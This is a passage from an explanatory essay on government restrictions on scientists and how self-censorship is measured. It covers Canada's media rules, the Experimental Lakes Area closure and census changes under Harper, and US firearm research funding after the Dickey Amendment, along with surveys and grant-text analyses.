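According to the analysis, coverage of climate change science fell by "over 80%". UPI and others reported this as a fall in Canadian coverage of climate change as a whole, but the clippings only show how often newspapers cited four people. The comparison also starts in 2007, when newspapers had more reason than usual to quote climate scientists because the UN's climate science panel published the main volumes of a major assessment between February and May.

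That probably explains some of the decline, though hardly all of it. In its own analysis, the department attributed the decline to the rules and noted that requests had dropped most among prominent outlets, which often had same-day deadlines. During the 2008 election campaign, a couple of interview requests went unanswered. One of them was "denied" after reaching the office of the environment minister, John Baird.

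Environment Canada replied that it had responded to 254 climate-related requests in 2008 and 428 in 2009, and that its scientists published about 700 peer-reviewed articles a year. The publication count is good evidence that the department wasn't suppressing the research itself, but the response counts are less reassuring because they include emails from press officers. The rules also failed to prevent surprises for the minister, since Canadian newspapers had published at least 47 articles about the muzzling of scientists by the time of the analysis.

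### What the Information Commissioner found

On 27 March 2013 Suzanne Legault, the federal Information Commissioner, opened an investigation in response to a complaint from a University of Victoria law clinic and the campaign group Democracy Watch. Legault enforced the Access to Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, so the complainants had to argue that restricting what scientists could say also restricted that right.

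The investigation took almost five years and covered 2002 to 2014. In the findings, which appear in the Office of the Information Commissioner of Canada's *2017-2018 Annexes*, Legault did not object to the policies as written. The wording of the government-wide policy hardly changed over the period, which began under a Liberal government. But she found that departments had not applied the policies in a way that met the public's need for information, and that this was affecting the access system. Investigators also observed fear among the public servants they dealt with, which matched the results of a large union survey.

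Of the seven bodies that Legault examined, all except National Defence had broken their own communications policies, according to National Observer's *Harper government broke its own rules by muzzling scientists, investigation finds* (2018). As with the Dickey Amendment, people who read only the text of the policies would have underestimated their effect.

The findings don't show how much of this came from ministers. Jake Enwright, a former spokesman for Harper's industry minister, said he "literally had to fight" with public servants to let a scientist speak to the media. He gave no details and had a motive to defend his party, but the claim is plausible. Officials may be blamed if an interview goes badly and have little to gain if it goes well, so many will refuse more requests than the minister would.

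### Experimenting on whole lakes

The best-known cut of the period was to the Experimental Lakes Area, a research station with 58 small lakes in northwestern Ontario. Most water pollution experiments use bottles or tanks, which are cheap but leave out much of what happens in a lake. Federal scientists at the station experimented on entire lakes. They measured a lake in its natural state, added a known amount of one substance, and compared the results with the lake's earlier record and with similar lakes nearby. The site was far from farms and factories, so other pollution was unlikely to affect the results.

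The station opened in 1968 because algae were choking Lake Erie. Many scientists blamed phosphorus from sewage and detergents, while soap companies blamed carbon. Some bottle tests supported the companies, since the algae in them seemed short of carbon. David Schindler's research team added phosphorus and nitrogen to Lake 227, which contained very little carbon. If the companies were right, nothing should have happened, but within weeks the lake was a "teeming green soup", according to Type Investigations' *Troubled Waters* (2013).

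Schindler (2012) explained in *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes* that the bottle tests had misled people because they didn't account for the carbon dioxide that a lake absorbs from the air. The lake absorbed enough carbon for its algae to grow in proportion to the phosphorus. In a second experiment, the team divided Lake 226 with a curtain and put carbon and nitrogen in both halves but phosphorus in only one. Algae clouded the half with phosphorus, and an aerial photograph of the result became famous. The curtain later leaked several times, so Schindler doesn't trust comparisons of the two halves over many years.

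By 1973 new laws had forced companies to reformulate their detergents. Lake Erie and many other lakes recovered after governments reduced phosphorus. Some scientists argue that nitrogen needs control too, but Schindler disagreed. Removing both nutrients from Winnipeg's sewage would cost an estimated four to eight times as much as removing phosphorus alone.

In 1976 Schindler's team began adding sulphuric acid to Lake 223 to imitate acid rain. Over eight years they lowered its pH from 6.8 to 5.0. The pH scale is logarithmic, so the water became about 63 times more acidic. Fish stopped reproducing, as the team reported in *Long-term ecosystem stress* (1985). A small shrimp and a minnow that lake trout depended on for food had vanished by the time the pH reached 5.8, and the trout slowly starved. Laboratory tests had missed this because they looked for acid levels that kill fish directly. The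 findings influenced emission controls in Canada and the United States, which signed an agreement on acid rain in 1991.

Schindler's department was reluctant to pay for the acid experiment, so he got money from an Alberta oil sands research programme. Federal attempts to control scientists' speech began decades before Harper took office. When the foreign ministry demanded to screen what Schindler would tell American officials about acid rain, he took a day's holiday to testify.

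### The 2012 closure and the campaign against it

On 17 May 2012, a regional director of Fisheries and Oceans Canada, which ran the station, told the station's staff by telephone that it would close within a year. The department made no official announcement. The decision was part of a budget bill of more than 400 pages that also weakened the laws on fish habitat and environmental assessment.

The claimed saving was $2 million a year, about 0.04 percent of the $5.2 billion a year that the 2012 budget aimed to save. An opposition member complained in a debate reproduced on openparliament.ca (2012) that taxpayers had just spent $5 million on improvements to the station, including a new fisheries laboratory. The lease required the government to return the lakes to their natural state, which would have offset some of the saving.

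The government said it would concentrate on research that directly supported conservation and fisheries management, and that universities and other outside bodies were "better suited" to whole-lake experiments, according to openparliament.ca. It said early on that it hoped to find another operator, but few universities could afford to take over the station. Grants usually last a few years, too short to sustain the continuous records, by then four decades long, that made the lakes valuable. In April 2012 a federal research council had also stopped taking applications to the programme that covered the running costs of large research facilities.

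The interview rules now affected the debate about the closure, since staff at the station could not speak to the media without prior written consent. Diane Orihel, a doctoral student who was not a federal employee, put her thesis aside for most of 2012 to lead a campaign to save the site. In July more than a thousand people, many in white lab coats, marched on Parliament with a coffin to mourn "the death of evidence". Nearly 20,000 people signed petitions, according to *Experimental Lakes Area* (2012), a statement from the NDP, the main opposition party. The department refused to let the Type Investigations reporter visit, saying journalists would disrupt confidential negotiations, but he got in on a visiting scientist's road permit.

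Those negotiations were real, but the department began dismantling scientists' cabins in March 2013, before the talks had finished. Ontario offered money that spring. On 9 May, after seven months of talks, the department announced a preliminary agreement with the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a Winnipeg think tank (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2013). The institute took over on 1 April 2014.

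| Funder | Contribution to the station |
|---|---|
| Federal government, before the transfer | $2 million a year |
| Federal government, after it | $1 million over four years, plus surplus equipment |
| Ontario | Up to $2 million a year |
| Manitoba | $900,000 over six years |

The federal government saved money mainly by leaving Ontario to pay, so Canadian taxpayers as a whole saved very little. The change did have one advantage for the station's scientists, because the federal media rules did not apply to them once they stopped working for a federal department.

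The institute also needed legal permission to pollute the lakes, because the Fisheries Act forbids putting harmful substances in water where fish live. In April 2014 the government issued a regulation allowing this for research. The explanation in the Canada Gazette's *Experimental Lakes Area Research Activities Regulations* (2014) describes the work as "in the public interest". To qualify, the operator had to have a process for making its findings public, and the institute promised to publish results within two years of finishing an experiment. The requirement to have such a process suggests that the government was not determined to bury the station's findings.

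### The end of the compulsory census form

In June 2010 the government ended the compulsory long-form census, which had required one household in five to answer detailed questions on subjects such as income, education and housing. For 2011 the government replaced it with a voluntary survey sent to about one household in three. The short form, which counts the population, stayed compulsory.

Tony Clement, the minister responsible for Statistics Canada, argued that the state shouldn't threaten people with jail for refusing to say how many bedrooms they had. He also suggested that the agency was comfortable with a voluntary survey. Munir Sheikh, the chief statistician, couldn't contradict him while in office because advice to ministers is confidential. Sheikh resigned on 21 July and wrote publicly that a voluntary survey can't replace a compulsory census.

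A larger sample doesn't solve the problem Sheikh had in mind. If the people who answer differ from those who don't, the error before any adjustment is:

error = share who don't answer × (rate among those who answer − rate among those who don't)

Suppose, to use invented figures, that 12 percent of people who answer are poor, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. About 94 percent of households answered the 2006 long form, so the survey would have understated poverty by about half a percentage point. About 69 percent answered the voluntary version, which would have raised the error to about 2.5 points. Sending out more forms at the same response rate would not have reduced this error. Statisticians can correct for some of it, but they normally need data from a compulsory census to do so. Statistics Canada at first withheld the 2011 results for about a quarter of Canada's communities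 because too few people had replied.

The government didn't make the change to save money, since it expected the voluntary survey to cost about $30 million more. Privacy was a sincere concern for some conservatives, although few Canadians had complained to the privacy commissioner about the census. Parliament could have removed the threat of jail and kept the fines. Nobody has identified a census result that provoked the change, and the principle Clement defended would apply to any compulsory questionnaire, so the objection was to how the data were collected. The opposition parties, which outnumbered the Conservatives, passed a motion that September to restore the form, but it did not bind the government. The next government brought the form back in time for the 2016 census.

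### Retaliation, hostility or economy

The wish for consistent messages explains why Environment Canada wanted a press office to handle calls, but not why climate change and the oil sands needed political approval. Both subjects were awkward for Harper's government, which supported oil development and withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions. But a scientist with reassuring news about the climate would have needed the same clearance as one with bad news, so the media rules suggest standing hostility to a subject more than retaliation for a finding. The memo about extreme events comes closest to an exception.

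The station's critics in government never publicly objected to any of its results. Its most famous findings were decades old, and an earlier Conservative government had signed the acid rain agreement. Scientists said the department had tried to get rid of the station before, under both Liberal and Conservative governments. One federal scientist suspected a political motive because many research cuts fell in regions with oil and mining projects. But the scientist also thought someone inside the department must have suggested cutting the station, since people higher up would never have heard of it. The most likely explanation is that officials under real pressure to save money gave up a station they had long considered marginal. The government's dislike of environmental regulation probably made that choice easier.

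Climate research also lost funding without a formal closure. The Canadian Foundation for Climate and Atmospheric Sciences had received $110 million since 2000 and funded nearly 200 university projects, but the government gave it no money for new ones. The environment minister, Jim Prentice, said it was time to take stock of what the money had achieved. Such a review is normal for a grant programme, but the lack of new money left a polar research laboratory without funding, according to The Narwhal.

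The best evidence of retaliation concerns a much less famous body, the National Round Table on the Environment and the Economy, which advised the government on how to reconcile the two. Its reports had supported putting a price on carbon emissions. The 2012 budget ended its funding. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that Canadians could now get similar advice elsewhere. But Baird, who had become foreign minister, defended the closure by objecting to what the body had published. He told the House of Commons that taxpayers shouldn't have to pay for more than ten reports promoting a carbon tax.

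## Measuring self-censorship and lost research

Environment Canada could count lost press coverage in its leaked analysis because four scientists had been appearing in newspapers and then mostly stopped. Self-censorship is usually harder to count, because a scientist who decides not to study something leaves no proposal or rejection on record. Researchers have tried to estimate the loss by comparing research output with need, surveying scientists, questioning people after a political attack, and tracking words in grants and papers.

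### A simple model of silence

A scientist with an unwelcome finding will publish it if:

V > p × L

where V is the value the scientist places on publishing, p is the chance of retaliation as the scientist judges it, and L is the loss if retaliation comes.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 government scientists each have such a finding. Losing a job or a laboratory is as bad as publishing 20 average findings is good, so L is 20. Some scientists care about their finding more than others, and V is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Officials punish 1 percent of those who publish.

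If the scientists judge the risk correctly, p × L is 0.2, and only the 10 percent with the lowest V stay silent. If they think the risk is 5 percent, p × L is 1, and half stay silent.

| Chance of retaliation, as scientists see it | Stay silent | Publish | Punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 900 | 9 |
| 5% | 500 | 500 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

Even in the first row, 11 scientists keep quiet for each one whom officials punish. As fear grows, officials punish fewer scientists, because fewer do anything that officials would punish. This makes any tally of visible incidents hard to interpret. The Union of Concerned Scientists keeps one, using software to collect news coverage from which researchers pick out the attacks on science (Barbati-Dajches, Ellickson and colleagues, 2026, *Attacks on Science Tracker Methodology*). A year with few recorded incidents could mean that officials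 have relented, or that hardly anyone is taking risks any more.

Vague rules raise p for people whom a clear rule would not affect. If an agency published a list of ten forbidden topics, scientists working on anything else could estimate their own risk as near zero. NIH, the medical research agency, requires its staff to certify whether a "text analysis tool" has flagged words in a grant, but has not told them which words the tool looks for, according to Government Executive (2026). Some staff pooled their experience to make their own list, which ranges from "gender" to "vaccine acceptance". Anyone relying on such a list has good reason to avoid similar words too.

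The head of an agency may be more cautious than its scientists, because the head's L can include everyone else's programme. The model also leaves out the option of doing the same work under a different name, which sacrifices less than silence. It treats V as fixed, although some people care more about publishing once a politician has told them not to.

### Firearm research compared with deaths

In a 2017 letter to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, David Stark and Nigam Shah measured lost research on leading causes of death in the United States. For each of 30 causes, they estimated how much federal research funding and how many publications there would have been between 2004 and 2015 if both had followed death rates. Gun violence research received $22 million, 1.6 percent of the estimated $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on it, 4.5 percent of the estimated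 38,897. Sepsis, which killed about as many people, received more than a hundred times as much funding.

Deaths are a crude measure of the need for research. The economist John Lott, known for arguing that gun ownership reduces crime, made this objection in written testimony to a House subcommittee in March 2019, *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott 2019). He argues that a dollar spent on gun research may not save as many lives as a dollar spent on heart disease research. Laboratory work also costs more than analysing crime figures. He adds that a search of medical journals misses work by economists and criminologists, who write about guns but seldom about lung disease.

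In the letter's results, research on falls had even less money relative to deaths than research on guns, and no lobby campaigns against the study of falls. Some of the shortfall for gun research therefore probably reflects how little the government spends on injuries in general. The comparison also covers a single period, so it can't show whether gun research was any closer to the expected level before Congress cut its funding in 1996.

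### Whether firearm research fell after 1996

In January 2013 the campaign group Mayors Against Illegal Guns said that academic publishing on firearm violence had fallen by 60 percent between 1996 and 2010. The group had measured gun research as a share of all medical articles. Lott told the subcommittee that gun research had not fallen. By his count, the number of medical journal articles about firearms was roughly flat from 1996 to 2012, while medical articles overall rose by 133 percent.

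These two claims are almost the same result. If one number stays flat while the total grows by 133 percent, its share becomes:

1 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 0.43

of what it was, a fall of 57 percent. Lott also counted pages, since several short papers may involve less work than one long one. He found 459 pages in 1996, 753 in 2002, 456 in 2012 and 1,202 in 2014. With those figures, almost any answer is available.

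| What is counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| CDC funding for firearm research | 1996–2012 | −96% |
| Firearm articles as a share of all medical articles | 1996–2012 | About −57% |
| Firearm articles in medical journals | 1996–2012 | Roughly none |
| Pages in those articles | 1996–2012 | −1% |
| Pages in those articles | 1996–2002 | +64% |
| Pages in those articles | 2002–2012 | −39% |
| Pages in those articles | 1996–2014 | +162% |

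Everytown's funding figure is the most relevant to whether CDC gave up gun research. The other figures cover the whole field, and their meaning depends on how much gun research would have grown without the Dickey Amendment. Using the share assumes it would have grown as fast as the rest of medicine, while using the plain count assumes it wouldn't have grown at all. Guns killed about 34,000 Americans in both 1996 and 2012, so the number of articles per death was flat too.

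Lott's best argument is that few firearm papers had federal funding. He found that only 3.2 percent of those published from 1992 to 2013 acknowledged federal money, and the share was slightly higher from 2000 on than before. If so, the loss of CDC's grants can't have stopped many papers, but it could have stopped the expensive ones. The 1993 study of guns in the home needed hundreds of interviews, but in a count of articles it is equal to a two-page commentary.

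His funding table also contains evidence against him. He uses it to show that federal money for firearm research rose from $1.9 million a year in 2011–2014 to $10.8 million a year in 2015–2018. But the table also lists a total of $21.0 million for 2008–2014, of which $7.6 million came in the last four years, leaving about $4.4 million a year for 2008–2010. Federal funding therefore fell by more than half around the time that Congress extended the restriction to NIH. The totals are small, so a few large grants could have caused some of the drop.

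Lott is right that the amendment did not stop firearm research, and that some of its critics wrote as if it had. But his data don't support his conclusion that it didn't reduce research at all. He concedes that more federal money might have led to more research between 1996 and 2012. Firearm research stayed flat over those 16 years while medical publishing more than doubled, which is compatible with a large loss.

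### Surveys of government scientists

Another approach is to survey government scientists. In June 2013 the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada (PIPSC), the union representing most of the country's federal scientists, had a polling firm invite 15,398 members to answer questions about the Harper government's media rules and political interference. According to PIPSC's *The Big Chill* (2013), 4,069 took part. Ninety percent said they could not speak freely to the media about their work. If their department did something that could harm the public, 86 percent did not think they could say so publicly without censure or retaliation.

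The famous 90 percent figure comes from a poor question. The survey asked members whether they were allowed to speak "freely and without constraints", and many employees of any large organisation would say no. Half of respondents knew of cases in which interference had compromised health, safety or the environment, but hundreds of them may have had the same case in mind.

Questions about the respondent's own experience are more useful. Over the previous five years, 37 percent of respondents said, press officers or managers had stopped them from answering a question they had the expertise to answer. 24 percent said they had often or sometimes been asked to leave out or alter technical information for non-scientific reasons, though these requests could have come from a company or campaign group. Counting only requests from managers and political staff, the figure was 19 percent.

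PIPSC gave a margin of error of 1.6 points, which covers only the luck of a random draw. It doesn't cover the possibility that members with a grievance were keener to reply. The extreme cases give an idea of how much that could matter. If none of the 11,329 people who ignored the survey had ever been stopped from answering a question, the true figure would be:

0.37 × 4,069 ÷ 15,398 ≈ 10 percent

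If all of them had, it would be 83 percent. Neither extreme is likely, but even the lower one means about 1,500 scientists. Global News reported that Greg Rickford, the minister of state for science, replied to the survey by citing the government's record investments in science. His reply didn't address whether scientists could talk about their work.

The union repeated the survey in 2017, after Justin Trudeau's government had told scientists they could speak. PIPSC's *Defrosting Public Science* reports that the share who said they couldn't speak freely fell from 90 to 53 percent, and the share who feared censorship or retaliation fell from 86 to 73 percent. The share who had been stopped from answering a question fell from 37 to 20 percent, but the 2013 question covered five years, while the 2017 one covered the time since the change of government, less than two years. Scientists had fewer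 chances to be stopped in the shorter period, so this comparison can't show that being stopped had become less common.

The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) has run similar surveys of US agencies. In 2018, working with Iowa State University, it sent a survey to more than 63,000 scientists at 16 agencies (Goldman, Carter and colleagues, *Perceived losses of scientific integrity under the Trump administration*, 2020). A little over 4,200, or about 7 percent, answered (UCS, *New Survey Offers First Look into Science in the Trump Era*, 2018). A survey four years later found better morale and less interference under President Biden (Desikan and Carter, *Getting Science Back on Track*, 2023).

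The improvement is plausible, but the later report covers only six agencies. The sponsor also affects who replies. The group had publicly opposed many of the first Trump administration's policies, so a scientist who liked those policies might well have deleted the invitation. A scientist who feared being identified might have done the same, and nobody knows which happened more often.

### Researchers whose grants appeared on a list

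The sociologist Joanna Kempner's study, the best on how a political attack changes research, avoids part of this problem because she began with a fixed list of people. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Pennsylvania Republican, tried to cancel five NIH grants, four of them for research on sexual behaviour. The House rejected his amendment by two votes. That October, members of Congress questioned NIH's director about ten grants. A committee employee then sent NIH the wrong document, a list of more than 250 grants, mostly on sex, drug use and HIV. A conservative Christian lobbying group later said it had written the list. NIH reviewed all the grants, declared them sound and cancelled none.

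Two to three years later, Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, interviewed 30 of the researchers for about an hour each and used their answers to design a survey. She sent it to all 162 people whose grants Congress had named, and 82 replied.

| What they reported doing because of the controversy | Share or number |
|---|---|
| Removed "red flag" words from later NIH proposals | 51% |
| Dropped studies or did not renew them | 17% |
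| Reframed studies to make them less sensitive | 7% |
| Changed jobs, left the country or left academic research | 4 people |

Nobody on the list had lost a grant, but in terms of the model, a House vote that narrowly failed and an email sent by mistake had raised p enough to change what many of them did. Most of these researchers just changed how they described their work. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one said. NIH's own project officers often recommended such changes. More than half of those on the list thought NIH had become less likely to fund sex research, but only about a third thought the controversy had hurt their own chances of NIH funding. Kempner attributes this difference to their belief that careful wording would protect them.

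About a tenth felt proud to be on the list. But even people who said being listed had strengthened their commitment censored some of what they wrote.

Kempner's study has no baseline from before the list. She asked people to remember why they had acted as they did, and a researcher whose proposal failed in 2005 might blame politics for an ordinary rejection. She had no comparison group of similar researchers who weren't on the list, and she says the study can't prove cause. Three people refused to take part because they feared a subpoena, while eight were eager to talk, so the sample could understate or overstate self-censorship. The 17 percent of respondents who dropped studies are about 14 people, or 9 percent of everyone on the list if nobody who ignored the survey did the same.

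### Academic researchers in 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys suggest that many researchers who were never named on a list have reacted in a similar way. In autumn 2025 the research organisation Ithaka S+R wrote to 225,663 addresses at American universities. *The Impact of State and Federal Policies on Academic Researchers* (Ruediger, McCracken and Barefield, 2026) analysed 4,003 responses. Twenty percent of respondents said they had avoided certain research topics in the past five years because of state laws or policies. The figure was 29 percent in the 21 states with laws restricting what universities may teach about subjects such as race and gender.

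Unless more than two-thirds of the sample lived in those states, which is unlikely, some respondents elsewhere must also have said they were avoiding topics because of state law. They may have feared laws that hadn't passed yet, or read the question loosely. The differences between fields give more reason to trust the answers. Researchers in education and nursing were about twice as likely as social scientists to have avoided a topic, and mathematicians were much less likely. If respondents had only been expressing general anger at politicians, mathematicians should have reported avoiding topics about as often as the others.

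The survey had no question about whether federal policy had led anyone to avoid a topic. SciOPS, a panel of academic scientists run from Arizona State University, was surveyed about self-censorship since January 2025. *US Researchers Say Trump's Attack On Science Has Resulted In Self-Censorship*, an article in The Conversation by two of the researchers, reports that of 280 scientists, more than a third had abandoned plans on at least one topic, almost half had reframed topics and 43 percent had warned students or collaborators to be careful in public. According to the university's summary, 55 percent had edited keywords in proposals. The article describes this group as having "reviewed or adjusted" keywords, so some may have checked their wording without changing it.

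The share who changed their words is close to Kempner's 51 percent, but the share who gave up a topic is about twice what Kempner found. The questions differed, as did the respondents, who in Kempner's study had all been named in Congress. A higher figure still makes sense, because NIH cancelled no grants in 2003, while many agencies cancelled grants in 2025. In the Ithaka survey, 8 percent of respondents had lost a grant that year.

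| Survey | Invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kempner, 2006 | 162 | 82 | 51% |
| PIPSC, 2013 | 15,398 | 4,069 | 26% |
| PIPSC, 2017 | 16,377 | 3,025 | 18.5% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists, 2018 | Over 63,000 | Over 4,200 | About 7% |
| Ruediger and colleagues, 2025 | 225,663 | 4,003 after cleaning | 2.98% |

A survey with a 3 percent response rate can show that self-censorship exists in many fields, but only roughly how common it is. Government scientists are even harder to survey. Agencies put some staff on leave in the summer of 2025 after they spoke out, and later fired some of them, according to Inside Climate News' *Fearing Retaliation, Scientists Are Struggling to Share Impacts of Federal Cuts*. Others will talk only anonymously. In a 2025 survey of ecological researchers, reported by The Wildlife Society, 48 percent of respondents mentioned being silenced in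 answers to open-ended questions, a high share for a subject they had to bring up themselves.

### Words in grants and papers

Searching grant texts for particular terms doesn't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to reply, and a computer can search all of them. But when a term becomes rarer, researchers may be doing less work on the subject or just describing it differently. The climate news site Grist found that National Science Foundation grants mentioning "climate change" fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, a drop of 83 percent. The foundation had approved fewer climate grants, but mentions of "extreme weather" rose, which suggests that some applicants had switched terms. The conservative Washington Free Beacon's *Share of NSF Grants With DEI Language Reaches Lowest Point Since 2001* reports a count of diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) terms, but the analyst who did the count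 couldn't tell whether applicants had changed their research or only their vocabulary.

The timing of a change in wording can also mislead. A study in the Christmas 2025 issue of *The BMJ* covered 17,701 newly awarded NIH grants. The diversity-related words it tracked became 51 percent less frequent between October and November 2024, according to BMJ Group. From January 2024 to June 2025, the fall was 25 percent. The sharp drop is odd because President Trump did not take office until January 2025, and researchers would have written the proposals behind the November awards long before the election.

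Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, offer a likely explanation. Among awards NIH issued before the inauguration, they found that 23 percent of the summaries containing flagged words had changed, evidently because someone revised them afterwards, compared with 0.8 percent of other summaries. A summary in the public database can therefore be newer than its award date, and some of the November drop may be due to later editing.

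Xie and colleagues' study is the most informative of the text studies because it followed the same projects from one year to the next. In March 2025 NIH told its staff to have DEI language removed from awards that didn't support DEI activities. Of 5,461 continuing awards whose summaries had contained a flagged term, 40 percent contained none a year later, up from less than 0.1 percent the previous year. NIH requested many of these edits, so they reflect compliance as well as self-censorship.

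The edits also changed the government's statistics. NIH uses software to sort its grants into more than 300 spending categories based on their text. Among continuing projects in the minority health category, 99.4 percent of those with unchanged summaries stayed in it, compared with only 15.7 percent of those whose summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group. The reclassified projects kept their funding, but in the data that Xie and colleagues used, they account for about a fifth of the fall in reported spending on minority health. The published totals therefore make it look as if NIH had withdrawn that money.

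It is less clear whether the research itself changed. Reviewers compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped a group's name, and found that 49 had rewritten an aim or another substantive part of the study concerning that group. But by September 2026, 4.5 percent of clinical trials linked to such projects had ended, compared with 2.5 percent of other trials, a difference that could be due to chance. Kempner warned in 2008 that cleaned-up titles would make it hard to tell whether funding for sexuality research had fallen.

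Rewording also protects people only if officials object to the words themselves. Of the awards that named sexual and gender minorities, 47 percent were terminated at some point after the inauguration, compared with 5 percent of all awards. The difference remained large after Xie and colleagues adjusted for the number of flagged words in each summary. Many of the terminated awards may since have been reinstated.

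Agency web pages are easy to compare in the same way, but a press office or political appointee may have edited them. A change there is therefore better evidence of control over publication than of self-censorship by scientists.

Economics working papers come closer to isolating that choice, because no agency approves their wording and few of their authors have federal grants. Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, collected 28,081 of them from January 2020 to June 2026. They looked for words on a list of terms flagged by federal agencies, which newspapers published in early 2025, and used a language model to pick out the papers that used them in connection with gender, race or the environment. They then compared American universities that get a large share of their research money from the federal government with those that get a smaller share:

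effect = change at more dependent universities − change at less dependent ones

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a change in fashion among economists. It left a fall of 2.7 percentage points, which is substantial given that about 11 percent of all the papers used flagged words in this way. The fall also appeared in papers that acknowledged no federal funding, so Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship explains it better than cancelled grants. About half of it came from papers whose main question was about gender, race or the environment, which suggests that some economists may have changed their subject as well as their vocabulary.

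The result is not very robust. When the researchers classified each author by their own university instead of by where most of the paper's team worked, the fall shrank to 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. A simple count of papers with any flagged word in the abstract showed no effect, though many of those words, such as "equity" and "bias", have ordinary technical meanings in economics. The method also measures only differences between universities, so it would have found no effect if economists everywhere had become equally cautious.

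### Studies never proposed and people who left

The text studies all rely on written records. Grant databases list only funded proposals, so they don't show whether a topic disappeared because researchers stopped proposing it or because reviewers stopped approving it. An agency could distinguish the two by publishing the number of applications it receives on each subject, including those it rejects. Those counts would still miss ideas that students dropped after a supervisor's warning. Kempner's survey couldn't reach such students either, because everyone on her list already had a grant.

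Staff surveys have a similar blind spot, since they reach only people who still work there. Suppose that an agency has 100 scientists, 40 of whom censor themselves, and 15 of those 40 leave. A new survey would find:

25 ÷ 85 ≈ 29 percent

The figure has fallen from 40 percent, though nobody is speaking more freely. This distortion matters more when many people leave at once. The US federal workforce shrank 9.9 percent, from 2.31 million in September 2024 to 2.08 million in January 2026, according to Eos. A survey of federal scientists in 2027 could show an improvement on 2018 partly because the unhappiest people had left.

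Asking people whether they intend to leave is a poor substitute for counting those who do. In the Ithaka survey, 11 percent of respondents said that restrictions on research had led them to look for work outside academia, in another state or abroad, but many people who look for a job stay where they are. Kempner could identify four researchers who had changed careers because she contacted the people Congress had named in 2003, wherever they were working by 2006. Researchers could do the same kind of study after a round of cuts at an agency if someone keeps a copy of the earlier staff list.

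## How programmes recover, and how long it takes

Two days after taking office in November 2015, Justin Trudeau's government announced that Canada's federal scientists could speak to reporters. In a 2017 survey by their union, about half said they still couldn't speak freely. A government can restore legal permission overnight, but it can't restore funding until there is a budget. Replacing trained people takes longer, because a student who starts a doctorate today may not run a large study for ten years. Trust can be just as slow to return. If a body stops collecting data for several years, later funding can't recover most of what was missed.

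Firearm research in the United States lost some of all of these after 1996, and its recovery is unusually well documented.

### Permission without money

The Dickey Amendment never banned research, so technically there was no permission to restore. TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* reports that the gun industry's trade association made this point in 2018. Officials still had to keep repeating that the amendment did not ban research.

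President Obama's order of January 2013 came a month after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Obama also sought $10 million for firearm research at CDC. Beckett (2014) reported in *Republicans Say No to CDC Gun Violence Research* that Jack Kingston, the Georgia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee that funds CDC, said he would oppose the request. Congress did not provide the money. NIH funded just three studies in the next few years, while the Justice Department's research arm, which the amendment did not cover, awarded nearly $2 million for firearm research in 2014, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*.

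CDC told a senator in 2016 that it could legally fund studies of gun injuries. In February 2018 the health secretary, Alex Azar, told a House committee that the Dickey Amendment did not impede his department's research. That March, a month after a school shooting killed 17 people in Parkland, Florida, Congress repeated CDC's earlier position by recording Azar's view alongside a spending law.

Daniel Webster, who ran a gun policy centre at Johns Hopkins University, told Greenberg that the new language changed nothing, because CDC had always been free to spend its general violence-prevention money on guns. Representative Stephanie Murphy, who had worked on the text, was more hopeful. Her office suggested that CDC could start with its existing budgets of $28 million for injury prevention and $15 million for youth violence.

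CDC's director, Robert Redfield, said the agency was ready to do the research "if Congress chooses to give us additional funding", according to *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding*, by the gun-control group GIFFORDS. His caution was reasonable after what had happened in 1996. When Congress names the subject in a budget, members who dislike the results can't so easily accuse the agency of having chosen it.

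### The first $25 million

Democrats took control of the House in January 2019. That December, after 23 years, Congress restored funding for gun violence research, providing $25 million for FY2020 to be split between CDC and NIH, according to Marketplace's *Congress is funding gun violence research again for the first time* (2020). CDC announced its first 16 projects nine months later, in September 2020.

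The new programme was larger than the old one. The $2.6 million of 1996 was worth about $4.3 million in 2020 dollars, and CDC's half of the new $25 million was nearly three times that. But Congress has not raised the total since, and inflation has reduced its value by about a fifth.

How much total federal funding grew depends on what counts as firearm research. The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, found $137.1 million in health and veterans' agency grants since 2020, more than five times the $24.5 million of the previous five years. Using the $10.8 million a year in Lott's table for 2015–2018 as the baseline, the increase would be about two and a half times. On The Trace's count, the yearly $25 million could account for most of the new spending, so the field's federal support depends heavily on one decision Congress must repeat every year.

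### Papers, trials and new researchers

The combined number of registered trials and published papers on firearm injury was about 90 percent higher in 2020–2022 than in 2017–2019, according to ABC 17 News' *As guns rise to leading cause of death among US children*. The new funding can't have caused most of that increase. CDC made its first awards in September 2020, for projects lasting two or three years, so few of them could have produced a paper by the end of 2022. Gun deaths also rose sharply in 2020, which would have drawn researchers to the subject, and private foundations were already paying for much of the work.

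The field had also started growing again before Congress acted. *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018* found two periods of growth in publications, separated by a decline that began around 2000 and lasted about a decade. The second period of growth therefore started while CDC had almost no money for the subject.

The same delay between grants and papers makes new programmes look wasteful. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, counted about $53.7 million a year in grants from five federal agencies in 2020–2022, using a broad definition, and 65 papers a year that acknowledged those agencies. The ratio is:

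$53.7 million ÷ 65 ≈ $826,000 per paper

A hostile legislator could misuse that figure, which divides new grant funding by the number of papers, even though most of those papers came from older, smaller grants. The health agencies also funded 27 of the 28 experiments in the full 1985–2022 sample, and experiments cost more than analysing existing records.

People are harder to count. Wiebe (2024), in *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations*, traced who had trained whom. He defined founders as people who published their first firearm paper without a senior author who had already led a firearm paper, then looked for people whose first firearm papers those founders had supervised.

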